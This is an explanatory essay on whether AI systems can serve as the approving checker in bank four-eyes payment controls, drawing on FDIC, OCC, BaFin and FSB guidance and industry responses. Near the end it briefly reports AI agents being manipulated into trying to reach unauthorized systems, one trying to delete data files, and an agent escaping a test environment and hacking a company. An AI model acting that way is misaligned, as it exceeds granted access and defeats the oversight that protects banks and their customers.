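# Whether an AI system can serve as the checker in bank four-eyes controls

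## How four-eyes controls work in a bank

A four-eyes control requires a second party to approve certain kinds of action before they take effect. Banks use it for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as sending a large payment, changing a supplier's account details or lifting the block on a dormant account. The person who prepares the action is the maker, and the person who reviews it and then approves or rejects it is the checker. Many banks therefore call the control maker-checker. Bankers designed it for two people, and whether an AI system could replace the checker depends on what that second person contributes.

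### One payment, from entry to release

Suppose a bank owes 250,000 dollars to a company that installed new cash machines in the bank's branches. An employee in the payments department, the maker, receives the company's invoice and fills in a payment form with the supplier's name, its bank and account number, the amount, the date and the reason. She attaches the invoice and the purchase order, which records the bank's agreement to buy the machines at a stated price. The account number she enters is a new one, taken from an email that arrived a week ago, apparently from the supplier.

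Software tests the form before any colleague sees it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the usual settings to its examiners in *Wire Transfers* (2025). A bank can cap the amount each employee may enter or approve, restrict the hours for entering payments, block certain destination countries, require extra steps for a new recipient and run tools that look for unusual activity. The payment for the cash machines is within the maker's limit, comes during working hours and goes to a domestic bank. It passes, perhaps with a warning that the account number is new, but none of these tests can establish whether the supplier sent the email.

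The payment now waits for a checker. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes this step on the platforms Citi offers its business customers. The system sends the payment to a pool of checkers the business chose in advance, and one of them verifies it on a separate device and releases it. Kayhan, who works on fraud risk at Citi, advises naming at least three possible approvers for each transaction so that holidays and illness do not delay payments.

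Small payments often don't need a second person's approval. South Shore Bank explains in *Payments Approval*, a guide for its business customers, that a payment is exempt if it is below a set threshold or if the business has nobody else who can approve it. XTRM, a payments company, warns in an October 2026 guide to maker-checker that a low threshold sends approvers so many small payments that they start approving without looking, while a high one lets meaningful sums through without review.

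For a payment of 250,000 dollars, the bank in the example wants a fairly senior checker. He first checks that the amount on the form matches the invoice, that the invoice matches the purchase order, and that someone in the branches has confirmed that the machines arrived. He also searches past payments in case the bank has already paid this invoice.

So far, most of what the checker has looked at came from the maker. If he stops here, he knows only that the maker's documents agree with one another, and competently forged documents would too. To check the account number, he needs a source that neither the maker nor the email supplied. XTRM recommends verifying a change of bank details through a channel that the requester did not choose. The checker finds the supplier's telephone number in the original contract and calls it. The supplier confirms the new account, so the checker approves the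 payment. The system records who entered it, who approved it and when.

The bank then sends the money over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transferring large sums between banks. The FDIC reminds its examiners that Fedwire settlement is immediate, final and irrevocable. If the account number is wrong, the bank can ask the recipient to return the money but cannot cancel the transfer, so the review has to come first. Later, another employee reconciles the day's payments by comparing the bank's own list with records from a different system, so that a fault in the system that produced the list does not go unnoticed.

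Four-eyes controls depend on administrative settings. First Citizens, another American bank, tells business customers in *Dual Approval* that the control requires them to remove two permissions from every user. "Approve Own" lets people approve their own payments, and "Auto Approve" moves a payment from entered to approved without anyone reviewing it. The FDIC asks its examiners to confirm that no one with authority to send wires holds more than one set of login credentials, and that the administrators who create user accounts cannot make payments. This is probably because an employee with two logins can be both maker and checker, and an administrator who can also make payments could create a fake user to approve them.

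### Two purposes

Four-eyes controls exist to catch honest mistakes and to stop one dishonest person from acting alone. The FDIC explains in *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of its manual for examiners, that when two people take part in a transaction, the work of one serves as proof of the other's accuracy, and the possibility of fraud "diminishes considerably". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, likewise ties dual controls and segregation of duties to accurate processing and to preventing internal and external fraud in its handbook *Payment Systems*.

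The OCC's older handbook *Internal Control* (2001) lists distraction, carelessness, fatigue, errors in judgment and unclear instructions as sources of the mistakes that controls may detect. The maker of the cash-machine payment might type 2,500,000, or swap two digits of the account number. To catch such a mistake, the checker has to look carefully, know what a correct payment looks like, and not be prone to the same mistake. If the invoice is ambiguous and both of them misread it in the same way, the check will not catch the error.

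A dishonest maker might invent a supplier, forge an invoice and direct 250,000 dollars to a relative's account. Even a mediocre checker is an obstacle, because the maker has to deceive or recruit him, and either attempt may expose her. Kayhan counts deterrence among the benefits for this reason. This protection depends most on the maker being unable to choose the checker, instruct him or log in as him. The same separation helps against an outsider who has stolen one employee's password, since one login cannot release a payment.

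The suspicious email falls between the two cases. If it was a fake, the maker is honest but was fooled. Kayhan argues that a fraudster who tricks one employee must still get past a second, but this helps only if the second employee does not believe the same email. To catch this kind of fraud, the checker needs attention, knowledge and an independent source of information, much as when catching typing errors.

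XTRM calls catching errors the main day-to-day benefit and fraud protection the second, but it gives no figures, and the ranking probably varies with the kind of payment. These two purposes require different qualities in a checker, and an AI system could be suited to one but not the other. It might compare thousands of invoices with their payment forms without tiring, yet give no protection against an employee who can edit its instructions. A bank could also deny everyone in the payments department access to a program, so that no maker could influence it, and still find that it approves forged invoices an experienced clerk would have questioned.

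### Controls that resemble four-eyes approval

Dual control is the older banking term, and in its wide sense it covers any arrangement in which two people must act together or verify each other's work. *Internal Routine and Controls* separates joint custody from dual control. Under joint custody, two employees hold separate keys or combinations to the same vault, so neither can open it alone, but neither has to assess what the other is doing. The manual uses "dual control" only when one person verifies or approves another's work, which is the same as four-eyes approval. FDIC examiners still consider joint custody, dual control and separation of duties as distinct arrangements in *Management and Internal Control Evaluation* (2025).

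Software could easily hold a second key, since that takes no judgement, but a checker needs judgement to approve a payment to a supplier with a new bank account.

Segregation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person controls enough of it to commit and hide a fraud or error. In one of the FDIC's examples, a loan officer should not also pay out the loan. The division can work without anyone reviewing another person's work. If the employees who add suppliers to the bank's approved list cannot enter payments, and the makers who enter payments cannot change the list, a maker cannot pay an invented supplier. Four-eyes approval is one form of segregation, but a bank may use it with little other separation of duties, or separate duties with little four-eyes approval. Where a bank has too few staff to separate wire transfer duties, FDIC examiners look for compensating controls, and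 the FDIC gives dual approval as its example.

Some reviews, such as reconciliation, happen only after the action has taken effect. Banks also produce exception reports, which list unusual transactions for review by someone who had no part in them. The FDIC's manual recommends that every officer and employee be absent for two consecutive weeks a year, because a large embezzlement usually requires the embezzler to be present to alter records and answer questions. This works only if someone else does the absent person's job. Such reviews can uncover a fraud that has run for months, and the prospect of them may deter a thief, but they come too late to stop a single irrevocable wire.

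The remaining controls are the automatic validation rules applied to the cash-machine payment at the start. A validation rule is a fixed test, such as "reject any payment above this employee's limit", that always gives the same result for the same data. Supervisors have long counted such tests as controls. In 2001 the OCC included "computer-programmed controls" in its examples of independent checks, alongside account reconciliation. However, it listed approvals separately and assigned them to "an appropriate level of management", with dual signatures for transactions over a specified limit.

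In the same period, the FDIC wrote in *Internal Routine and Controls* that "automated dual control methods are superior to the manual procedures" if banks use them conscientiously. It meant a computer that blocks certain transactions until two people have entered their codes. These methods still required a second person, though a modern reader might assume that the computer replaced one.

"Four eyes" also has a separate meaning in banking law. Article 13 of *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) lets national authorities license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business, and people in the industry often call this the four-eyes principle. This rule concerns who runs the bank, so a bank could comply with it and still let a single clerk send wires.

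### Where AI enters

Banks have for some time used software that learns from data to do one job, such as scoring card transactions for signs of fraud. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, usually from an outside supplier, on which a bank or its vendors can build many applications. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to written instructions. It can read an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, compare it with a purchase order and explain briefly why they differ. Unlike a validation rule, it can also make errors that no programmer wrote into it. Because one model can serve many applications, the maker and the checker in a bank might be the same model given two sets of instructions.

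An AI agent plans and takes actions in other systems as well as producing text. In the payments department, an agent could open the supplier's email, extract the account number, fill in the payment form and submit it. With the right permissions, it could also approve the form.

Once either role can go to a machine, there are four arrangements to consider:

- (A) Human maker, AI checker. The employee enters the 250,000-dollar payment, and an AI system reviews it and releases or rejects it.
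- (B) AI maker, human checker. An agent prepares the payment from the invoice, and an employee reviews and releases it.
- (C) AI maker, AI checker. One AI system prepares the payment and another approves it.
- (D) An AI check before a human checker. An AI system examines the payment first and flags anything odd, such as the new account number, and an employee then makes the decision as before.

The dispute is about A and C, because in B and D a person still gives the final approval before the money leaves, though that person may check badly. Under A, only software can stop a dishonest employee's payment, so both of the control's purposes are at stake. Under C, a payment can settle before any person sees it, and if the two systems share a foundation model, they may well misread the same invoice in the same way.

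## Whether software can be the second person that the rules require

Bank supervisors mostly wrote their general control rules for human staff, so whether a program can be the checker depends on how strictly one reads them. If a rule requires a second person, another employee must approve the bank's 250,000-dollar payment for its cash machines. If the rule requires only a result, such as divided duties or properly authorised payments, the bank can at least argue that its software achieves it.

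### What the rules call for

The clearest requirement for a person is in the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, which defines dual control to mean that "the work of one person is verified or approved by another". Lifting certain holds on a computer also takes "the action of two people". The OCC's handbook (2001) comes close to this requirement with its dual signatures for large transactions, since only people signed at the time. The OCC still lists the handbook on its website.

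Both texts are guidance for examiners, and the law behind them is looser. The OCC summarises a federal regulation that requires a national bank to have controls suited to its size and the risk of its activities, with adequate procedures to safeguard assets. That summary doesn't mention a second person. The FDIC's wording also varies. On segregation of duties, it refers to "two or more persons or departments", and a department could in principle use a machine to do its part.

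The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets the de facto minimum standards for supervisors worldwide in its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). Its principle on internal control treats "checks and balances" and the "four-eyes principle" as the same thing, and gives cross-checking, double signatures, segregation of duties and dual control of assets as examples. Some of these require people, such as the two signatories for double signatures, while others require only a result, such as cross-checked records, which a program can produce. The Committee also expects staff in control functions to have "sufficient expertise and authority" to restrain the business side, and it wants their pay set independently of the business they oversee, so it evidently had salaried employees in mind.

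In European Union law, *Article 88 Governance arrangements* makes a bank's management body, or board, "accountable for the implementation of the governance arrangements", including segregation of duties, but does not specify who must review a given payment. The article is in the same 2013 directive as the rule that two people must direct a bank. The European Banking Authority (EBA) wrote its guidelines on internal governance, in effect since the end of 2021, under another article of that directive to make banks' arrangements more consistent across the EU. The amendments proposed in the EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) keep separate chapters for risk management, compliance and internal audit, so the guidelines also divide a bank's work between functions.

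Germany has a more detailed rule for lending in BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the German financial supervisor's minimum requirements for risk management. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026), it no longer covers large banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision, though some may keep applying parts of it voluntarily. Under MaRisk, a loan decision normally needs two approving votes, one from the front office, which brings in the business, and one from a back office that is separate from it all the way up to the management board. If a committee decides, the bank must set the majorities so that nobody can outvote the back office. If the two votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level.

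These votes belong to departments, but BaFin describes the back office's vote as the task of an employee, which suggests a person rather than software. The employee must have access to all the important loan documents but need not repeat the front office's work. BaFin asks for a plausibility check, which covers whether the front office's case is sound and whether the loan is defensible in its amount and form.

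Lower-risk loans need only one vote. Each bank sets the risk threshold itself, and BaFin expects standardised high-volume lending usually to fall below it. A small additional loan can qualify even if the customer's total borrowing does not. A bank may also need only one vote of its own when another firm initiates the loan, for example when a customer's main bank passes an application to a state development bank. Very small banks can do without the two votes if their managers handle the riskier loans themselves.

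Elsewhere in MaRisk, BaFin requires banks to have controls on loan processing to ensure that staff follow internal guidelines. It says banks *can* carry out these controls through the usual four-eyes principle, so a second person is one permitted method among others. In the letter that accompanied the new version, BaFin (2026) also lets banks consider alternative ways of managing and measuring risk, provided the general wording of the requirement covers them, and says that it has not lowered its standards.

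### The accountability argument

The case against an AI checker need not rest on the word "person". A critic can argue from what the second person contributes:

1. A four-eyes control requires a second accountable party.
2. An accountable party is someone whom others can question, discipline and hold liable.
3. Software cannot be questioned, disciplined and held liable in this way.
4. So software cannot be the checker.

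The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "accountable" keeps the same meaning throughout.

The rules only partly support the claim that the control requires a second accountable party. The FDIC uses the phrase "equally accountable", but in describing joint custody of a vault. It gives dual control three other purposes: ensuring that a transaction is properly authorized, recorded and settled. Software can check the recording and settlement. The authorization requirement gives the claim more support, because the board grants authority to managers, who grant it to staff within limits, and anyone who misuses it can lose it.

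There is also a practical case for an accountable checker. The FDIC wants each teller to have sole access to his or her own cash, because with a shared fund the bank may be unable to "fix responsibility" for a shortage. A recorded approval also helps fix responsibility. If the cash-machine supplier turns out to be fake, investigators can ask the checker what he saw and why he approved the payment. A checker who knows this has a reason to refuse when a colleague asks him to approve something without checking it. So the premise looks right for a control against fraud. It is weaker for a control against typing errors, because whether a reviewer notices two swapped digits doesn't depend on who would be blamed for missing them.

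The definition of accountability covers questioning, discipline and liability, which can exist separately. Questioning lets investigators learn the checker's reasons, discipline gives the checker a motive to be careful and honest, and liability determines who pays for a loss. Human checkers are much more useful for the first two purposes than for recovering a loss. A clerk who approves a bad 250,000-dollar payment in good faith might lose his job, but he is unlikely to repay the money.

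Responsibility to regulators also lies with people above the clerk. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual*, a bank's board delegates daily business to "its officers and employees" but remains responsible for the consequences of unsound policies and practices. The OCC holds that directors and senior managers cannot delegate their responsibility for internal control. Replacing the clerk with software would not change these responsibilities.

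The accountable party can also be an organisation. When BaFin lets a development bank approve a loan with one vote because another bank initiated it, BaFin seems to be relying on the other bank's judgement. An AI supplier could try to take a similar role by accepting contractual liability for every payment its system approved. That would settle who pays for a forged invoice, but investigators would still have nobody to question about why the system approved it.

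The claim about software is mostly true. A program has no job to lose, no licence to forfeit and no assets from which to pay damages. A bank can question it only in a limited sense. The bank can keep its logs, run the same payment through it again with one detail changed, or ask a language model to explain its approval, though the explanation, like a person's, may not describe what produced the decision. The bank can also correct or switch off a system that keeps making mistakes. This may prevent further mistakes, as dismissing a careless clerk does, but the bank cannot count on the threat of correction or shutdown to make the system careful.

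The word "party" is still ambiguous. The critic assumes that the checker must be accountable, but a supporter of AI checkers can answer that it is enough for somebody to be accountable for the check.

### Replies and counter-replies

A bank could name a manager as the owner of the AI checker. That manager would test it, choose its settings, and face questions and discipline if it approved a forged invoice. BaFin already accepts a similar division of responsibility for valuing collateral, such as a building that secures a loan. When a bank uses an advanced statistical model, the bank is responsible for the model's suitability and performance, while the expert valuer remains responsible for the valuation.

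An owner who never saw the payment did not review it. The head of the payments department already answers for everything the staff approve, but nobody counts the head as the second person checking each payment. If general responsibility were enough, every payment would pass the control as soon as the maker entered it, because every maker has a manager. BaFin's valuer differs because he answers for the valuation of a particular building, and BaFin requires him to be qualified to judge it and to take no part in the loan decision.

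Sampling the system's approvals does not make its owner the second reviewer of every payment. Suppose the system approves 4,000 payments a day and the owner reads 40 of them, chosen at random. A given forged invoice has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and if the owner reads the sample after release, the money has already gone. The owner learns something about how well the system works. But to be the second reviewer of the cash-machine payment, the owner would have to look at that payment before its release, which would turn the arrangement into D.

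Defenders of AI checkers can also point out that banks already release many small payments after automatic checks alone, and that the OCC counts such checks as controls. The OCC cites a securities law under which registered banks must execute transactions in line with management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation could be a standing instruction to pay any approved supplier up to 500 dollars when the invoice matches the order. In Germany, BaFin expects banks to state the products, segments and limits for which they permit automated lending decisions.

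These examples show that banks can do without a second reviewer for some transactions, but not that software has counted as the second reviewer. Under MaRisk, a lower-risk loan needs only one vote, so software isn't taking the place of a required second voter.

Language models are also less predictable than fixed rules, which weakens the comparison. A manager who approves the 500-dollar instruction knows exactly what kind of payment it lets through without seeing each one, but approving a language model as checker means authorising whatever it turns out to accept, perhaps including a forged invoice with a persuasive covering letter.

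A bank sets many of its own thresholds, so it could still install an AI checker and decide that payments of up to 250,000 dollars no longer need a second person. This would be more candid than calling the software a second person, but the bank would have to defend the new threshold to its supervisor. A good automatic check might make errors rarer, which would help the bank's case, but it would not make the remaining errors less costly.

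The most ambitious defence of an AI checker is that the control exists to detect errors and fraud, so whatever is best at detecting them satisfies the control. Some of the OCC's language fits this view. The OCC tells examiners to ask whether normal controls would promptly disclose an error and whether an employee could conceal one. An AI checker that the maker cannot influence would make concealment harder, since she could not bribe it or appeal to friendship, though she might be able to trick it.

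The rules require more than detection, however. The FDIC lists proper authority first among the purposes of dual control, and a checker who finds nothing wrong with a payment still commits the bank to it by approving it. BaFin's second vote is a judgement that a loan is defensible, and two competent people can disagree about that without either having made an error. The defence works best for routine payments, where the right answer is a matter of fact, but even there the bank would need evidence that its software catches what a person would.

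### Literal and purposive readings of the four arrangements

On a literal reading, words have their ordinary meaning, and "two people" means two human beings. On a purposive reading, a bank may use any arrangement that serves the purposes of the rule at least as well. The two readings give different answers for a rule written in terms of two people:

| Arrangement | Literal reading | Purposive reading |
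|---|---|---|
| A. Human maker, AI checker | Fails, with one person | Arguable, if the AI catches what a good checker would and the maker cannot influence it |
| B. AI maker, human checker | Fails on a strict count, with one person | Passes, if the checker reviews the payment properly and does not control the agent |
| C. AI maker, AI checker | Fails, with nobody | Hardest to defend |
| D. AI check before a human checker | Passes | Passes, if the human checker still reviews the payment |

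A strict reader finds only one person in B, although many people would regard it as obviously compliant because that person makes the final decision. The bank could reply that the employee who set the agent to work is the real maker. That is plausible if she told it to pay a particular invoice, but much less so if the agent collects invoices from an inbox by itself. A purposive reader cares more that the person who releases the money did not prepare the payment. If the checker also writes the agent's instructions, he controls both steps, and the arrangement no longer protects against a dishonest employee.

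D passes the literal test even if the checker clicks "approve" whenever the software raises no objection. A literal reader can therefore accept a worthless human review in D and reject a useful AI review in A. This is the best argument for reading the rules by their purpose, but examiners may still hold a bank to the words "two people".

The rules also restrict a machine's approval far more than its refusal. BaFin requires two *approving* votes, so a program that blocks a loan does not break the rule. If software stops the cash-machine payment until someone provides better evidence of the new account number, no money has left without a second person's consent. A bank can therefore give an AI system a veto without breaking a rule that requires two people, although wrongful refusals will delay payments to suppliers and annoy customers.

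C is harder to defend than A because the payment's only authority is the instructions management gave in advance, and investigators have no human maker to question.

The number of people matters less where a rule specifies only a result. BaFin wants banks to confirm, before paying out a loan, that the borrower has met the contract's conditions and that whoever approved the loan had the authority to do so. Software could plausibly perform both checks under A, and perhaps under C. But BaFin is open to alternative methods only within the general wording of each requirement, and for riskier loans that wording still calls for two votes on the loan itself.

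### What two vendors propose

Companies that sell AI to banks disagree about how much of the four-eyes control banks should keep. Sardine sells AI agents for compliance work, such as verifying new customers' identities and checking names against sanctions lists. In *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, it proposes that the agent recommend a decision and a human analyst accept or reject it, which is arrangement B. Sardine calls this consistent with the four-eyes principle, which it says "requires two individuals to review and approve decisions". The arrangement is consistent with that definition only if the agent counts as one of the individuals. Sardine is more convincing when it argues that existing staff still make the decisions, so the same people remain accountable if the AI is wrong.

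Sardine goes further and suggests using agents to review compliance officers' decisions, arguing that people get tired of repetitive work and agents are more consistent. This resembles A if the review comes before the decision takes effect. Sardine adds that once a team trusts an agent, it may let the agent decide some lower-risk alerts while a compliance officer reviews a sample. Sardine's answer on accountability then no longer works for alerts outside the sample, because no member of staff has decided them and no second party has looked at them.

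Banerjee (2025), in *Agentic AI in Banking*, expects banks to abandon two-layer checking altogether. He is an executive at WNS, which sells outsourcing and consulting services to banks. He wants to merge the maker's and checker's steps into a single AI decision rather than automate each separately, with people handling exceptions and sampling the results afterwards. He describes this as a move from "redundancy-based safety to intelligence-based assurance". He says processing times for high-volume tasks can fall by 70 to 80% and error rates by half, but gives no details of how these figures were measured.

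His proposal offers less protection than C, in which one system at least reviews another's work. If a single system misreads the supplier's account number and also decides whether to pay, it will probably approve its own mistake. A bank could defend the proposal for the small, routine payments that it already exempts from second approval. For the 250,000-dollar payment, the proposal fails on either reading because it removes both the second person and the second review.

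## What supervisors and auditors say about AI as a reviewer

The general control rules contain little about AI, but in 2026 several supervisors and standard-setters wrote about it directly. They accept AI that monitors more readily than AI that authorises. Monitoring means watching transactions or other systems and raising an alert if something looks wrong, while an authorisation lets an action take effect. The checker in a four-eyes control authorises, because the money for the cash machines leaves the bank once he approves the payment, so a supervisor's support for AI monitoring does not amount to acceptance of an AI checker.

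### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions are not legally binding. On 10 June 2026 it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. *Sound Practices* offers financial firms 12 practices to choose from and adapt to their size and the risk of each use. A bank that follows them is still subject to local rules, so a national requirement for two people would still apply.

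The tenth practice is human oversight. The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and it lists six common forms:

| Form | What it involves | Example in the draft | Does a person approve every action first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim | Yes |
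| AI-in-the-loop | AI supports human monitoring while people stay in control | Staff respond to automated alerts | Not necessarily |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot passes a frustrated customer to an employee | No |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Oversight of AI agents | No |
| Kill switch | People can stop or restrict the AI | Disabling algorithmic trading | No |
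| Contestability | People can appeal against the AI's output | A customer appeals against a refused loan | No |

Human-in-the-loop oversight of a payment agent is arrangement B, in which an AI system prepares the payment and an employee releases it. The FSB suggests this form where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a large payment the bank cannot reverse. AI-in-the-loop oversight is closer to arrangement D than to an AI checker, because the software raises alerts and people decide what to do about them.

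Human-on-the-loop oversight would let an AI system release ordinary payments alone and refer doubtful ones to an employee. The FSB lists a low confidence score as one reason for a person to step in. That works if the system gives doubtful payments low scores. A well-forged invoice may get a high score, in which case no employee will see it.

*Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, in The Asian Banker, describes an FSB case study of a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and the fraud team approves each rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also helped cut the bank's fraud losses, which were more than a fifth lower in the first half of its 2026 financial year than a year earlier. Because the team approves rules rather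 than transactions, one approval affects many later decisions. Such an approval is more like a manager's standing instruction to pay certain invoices than a checker's review of one payment.

The FSB doubts that people can closely monitor AI agents as the number of agents grows. The Asian Banker reports that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The FSB therefore accepts that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or "performed by AI", with firms and individuals keeping ultimate accountability. It does not extend this acceptance of AI to approving transactions.

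The draft also recommends benchmarking, in which a bank compares one model's output with another's, preferably from a model that uses different data or methods. A bank could compare its payment agent's output with a second model's to learn how often the two disagree. But the FSB presents benchmarking as a way to assess performance and does not suggest that a bank should release a payment because two models agree.

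### "Human approval or dual authorisation"

The FSB's draft comes closest to the four-eyes question in its advice on agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. It lists three controls: "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value", restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems, and audit trails of what agents do. It does not define dual authorisation or specify whether both authorisers must be human.

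The phrase is odd under either of its more familiar readings. If dual authorisation means approval by two people, a bank may choose between one person's approval and two people's, so it never has to use the stricter option. If it means approval by the agent and one person, it is hardly different from human approval of the agent's payment. Dual authorisation is a real alternative to human approval only if both authorisers can be machines. A bank defending arrangement C, with an AI maker and an AI checker, could argue that this reading best explains the word "or".

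"Dual authorisation" probably means approval by two people here, because the advice appears in a section on human oversight and bankers normally use the term that way. The FSB also explains that restricting agents' access to payment systems means "requiring human intermediation for execution". Even if two AI systems agreed on the cash-machine payment, an employee would still have to send it.

However, an employee who sends a payment hasn't necessarily reviewed it. A clerk could copy approved payments into Fedwire without opening an invoice. The FSB also introduces the list as steps that financial institutions take, so a bank could adopt dual authorisation without having a clerk send the payments.

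The FSB probably had human authorisers in mind, since it was borrowing a phrase from ordinary banking practice. But the wording is too loose for a bank to use it to justify an AI checker or for an examiner to use it to forbid one.

The FSB is clearer elsewhere in the same list, where it advises firms to define actions that agents may not take or that need *human* approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope a person first gave the agent. Under this advice, if a bank classes a 250,000-dollar payment to a new account as high-risk, the payment needs a person's approval regardless of how dual authorisation is defined.

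### What the industry asked for

The consultation closed on 22 July 2026. Respondents included the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks (FSB, 2026). A trade body and the largest American bank also replied, and both discussed at length how much of the reviewing should be done by people.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large financial firms through its member associations in Europe, Asia and North America. In its reply to the FSB, the GFMA (2026) asks for wording that doesn't seem to require human oversight in every case. It argues that for lower-risk uses and internal productivity tools, automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may be effective, and may be easier to sustain than manual reviews that add no value. All of these methods monitor or test a system, and the GFMA wants the firm to remain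 clearly accountable.

The GFMA also makes a request that could affect the checker more directly. It wants the FSB to clarify that using AI "to support or replace an existing process" should not automatically imply that the process has become riskier. A human check is an existing process, so a bank could cite this argument when replacing its checkers. The GFMA is right that the risk depends on the case, because a reliable program may catch more errors than an inattentive clerk. But replacing the clerk also changes whom investigators can question and how a dishonest maker might influence the check, so a bank would need to show more than an error rate equal to the clerk's.

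JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* repeats the FSB's ambiguous phrase, suggesting that firms set boundaries for agents, which may include "human approval or dual authorization" for some actions. It doesn't specify who the two authorisers would be. It calls human-in-the-loop oversight an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions. A large Fedwire payment is both irreversible and high-impact. The response adds that human review may have practical limits where several agents work together, and recommends automated safeguards to complement it.

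One of these safeguards, runtime enforcement, tests each action when an agent attempts it. Suppose a bank allows an agent to pay only its cash machine suppliers. If the agent tries to pay a law firm, the software blocks the payment. JPMorgan Chase describes this as "authorizing and constraining actions in-flight, before they take effect", which sounds a lot like a checker's job.

The resemblance depends on two meanings of "authorise". In computer security, software authorises an action by confirming that the user or agent has permission to take it, whereas a checker authorises a payment by deciding that the bank should make it. A forged invoice in the name of an approved supplier, for an amount within the agent's limit, would pass a permissions test even though the bank doesn't owe the money. Runtime enforcement is therefore closer to the validation rules that tested the cash-machine payment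 before anyone saw it. A bank could also have a language model judge the invoice, but it would then have to defend the model's judgement.

JPMorgan Chase also separates oversight from accountability. It defines accountability as identifiable people owning the system and the material decisions taken through it. Oversight includes the ways to review, challenge and stop what the system does, and much of it can be automatic. On this view, an AI system could do some of the reviewing while a named manager remained accountable. That supports the argument that somebody must be accountable for the check even if the checker is not. But the bank does not argue that an AI review satisfies a rule requiring a second person.

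Its proposal for records would at least help investigators under arrangement C, because firms could reconstruct who authorised a material action, within what scope, and how authority passed from one agent to the next. For instance, a manager might authorise an agent to handle invoices up to 300,000 dollars, and that agent might ask another to check the account number. The records would identify the manager and the limit she set, but she still would not have judged this particular invoice.

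JPMorgan Chase says these practices are part of a framework it is building for more advanced agents in future. The Asian Banker reports that Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, thought longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. The industry's replies are therefore better evidence of the freedom that banks want than of how well AI reviewers work.

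### The final guidance

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. A Reuters article in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after the consultation. The FSB called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. The 12 practices are still voluntary, as DIGIT reported in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), and smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need less.

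A trigger is a condition that stops an agent until a person approves the next step. The cash-machine payment could set off several, since it is large, goes to a new account and cannot be reversed. It would be safer for a bank to put these triggers in fixed rules outside the agent. If the agent itself decides whether a payment is risky enough to refer to a person, an email that misleads it about the account number may also mislead it into treating the payment as normal.

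The triggers should logically apply to an AI checker too, because a system that can release a payment is an agent taking an action. Arrangements A and C would then both need a person's approval for any payment that sets off a trigger. Under A, where the maker is human, that person would be a second employee. The triggers don't settle whether an AI system may act as checker for smaller payments that don't set them off.

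Neither Reuters nor DIGIT reports whether the FSB kept the words "dual authorisation". If it did, the new emphasis on human approval makes it harder to argue that two AI systems would be enough to authorise a large payment.

The FSB also dropped its June recommendation that firms adapt their human resources controls as the number of agents grew, "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase had objected to this description, arguing that firms should focus on being able to trace and supervise what agents do. In the final guidance, according to The Express Tribune, the FSB instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

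Comparing agents to employees is still partly useful, because an agent also needs its own identity, limited access to systems and somebody responsible for it. But calling agents employees also made it easier to claim that one clerk and one agent are two members of staff and so meet the four-eyes requirement. The FSB probably did not intend that claim, and its new wording does not support it.

Recent failures help explain the caution. DIGIT describes an FSB case study in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. According to Reuters, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

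These incidents involved agents with access to other systems, and an AI checker needs the same kind of access to release payments. A monitor may need only read access. A false alarm from a monitor takes up some of an employee's time, whereas one wrong approval of the cash-machine payment could cost the bank 250,000 dollars. This difference is a good reason to treat monitoring and authorising separately, even when the same model could do both.

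### Other regulators

In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, finished a toolkit for supervising AI. According to The Asian Banker, some IOSCO members are trying out AI systems that evaluate and supervise other AI systems. IOSCO calls this "AI as a judge", though the practice as described is monitoring rather than decision-making. The experiments are also run by regulators, not banks, so a bank can't cite them as a precedent for letting one AI system approve another's payments. It could still use an AI judge to grade a checker's past decisions, with a person reading the cases that the judge marks as wrong.

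In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the OCC revised their guidance in April 2026 on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a faulty model, such as one that underestimates the risk of a loan. *Control 2.6*, an unofficial compliance guide, says the new version, SR 26-2, keeps the main ideas of its predecessor, including independent validation, continuing monitoring and "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the knowledge and independence to find a model's faults. But the supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

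The exclusion could mean that different rules apply to two models checking the same payment. The guidance presumably still covers a conventional statistical model that gives the cash-machine payment a fraud score. It excludes a language model that reads the invoice and decides whether to release the money, although that model has more influence over the outcome. The exclusion neither permits nor forbids an AI checker, and the OCC's requirements for internal control still apply to the payment. But it leaves the bank without a familiar standard for showing an examiner that the checker works. The bank can still have independent staff validate the language model, but it cannot assume that passing the older tests will satisfy the examiner.

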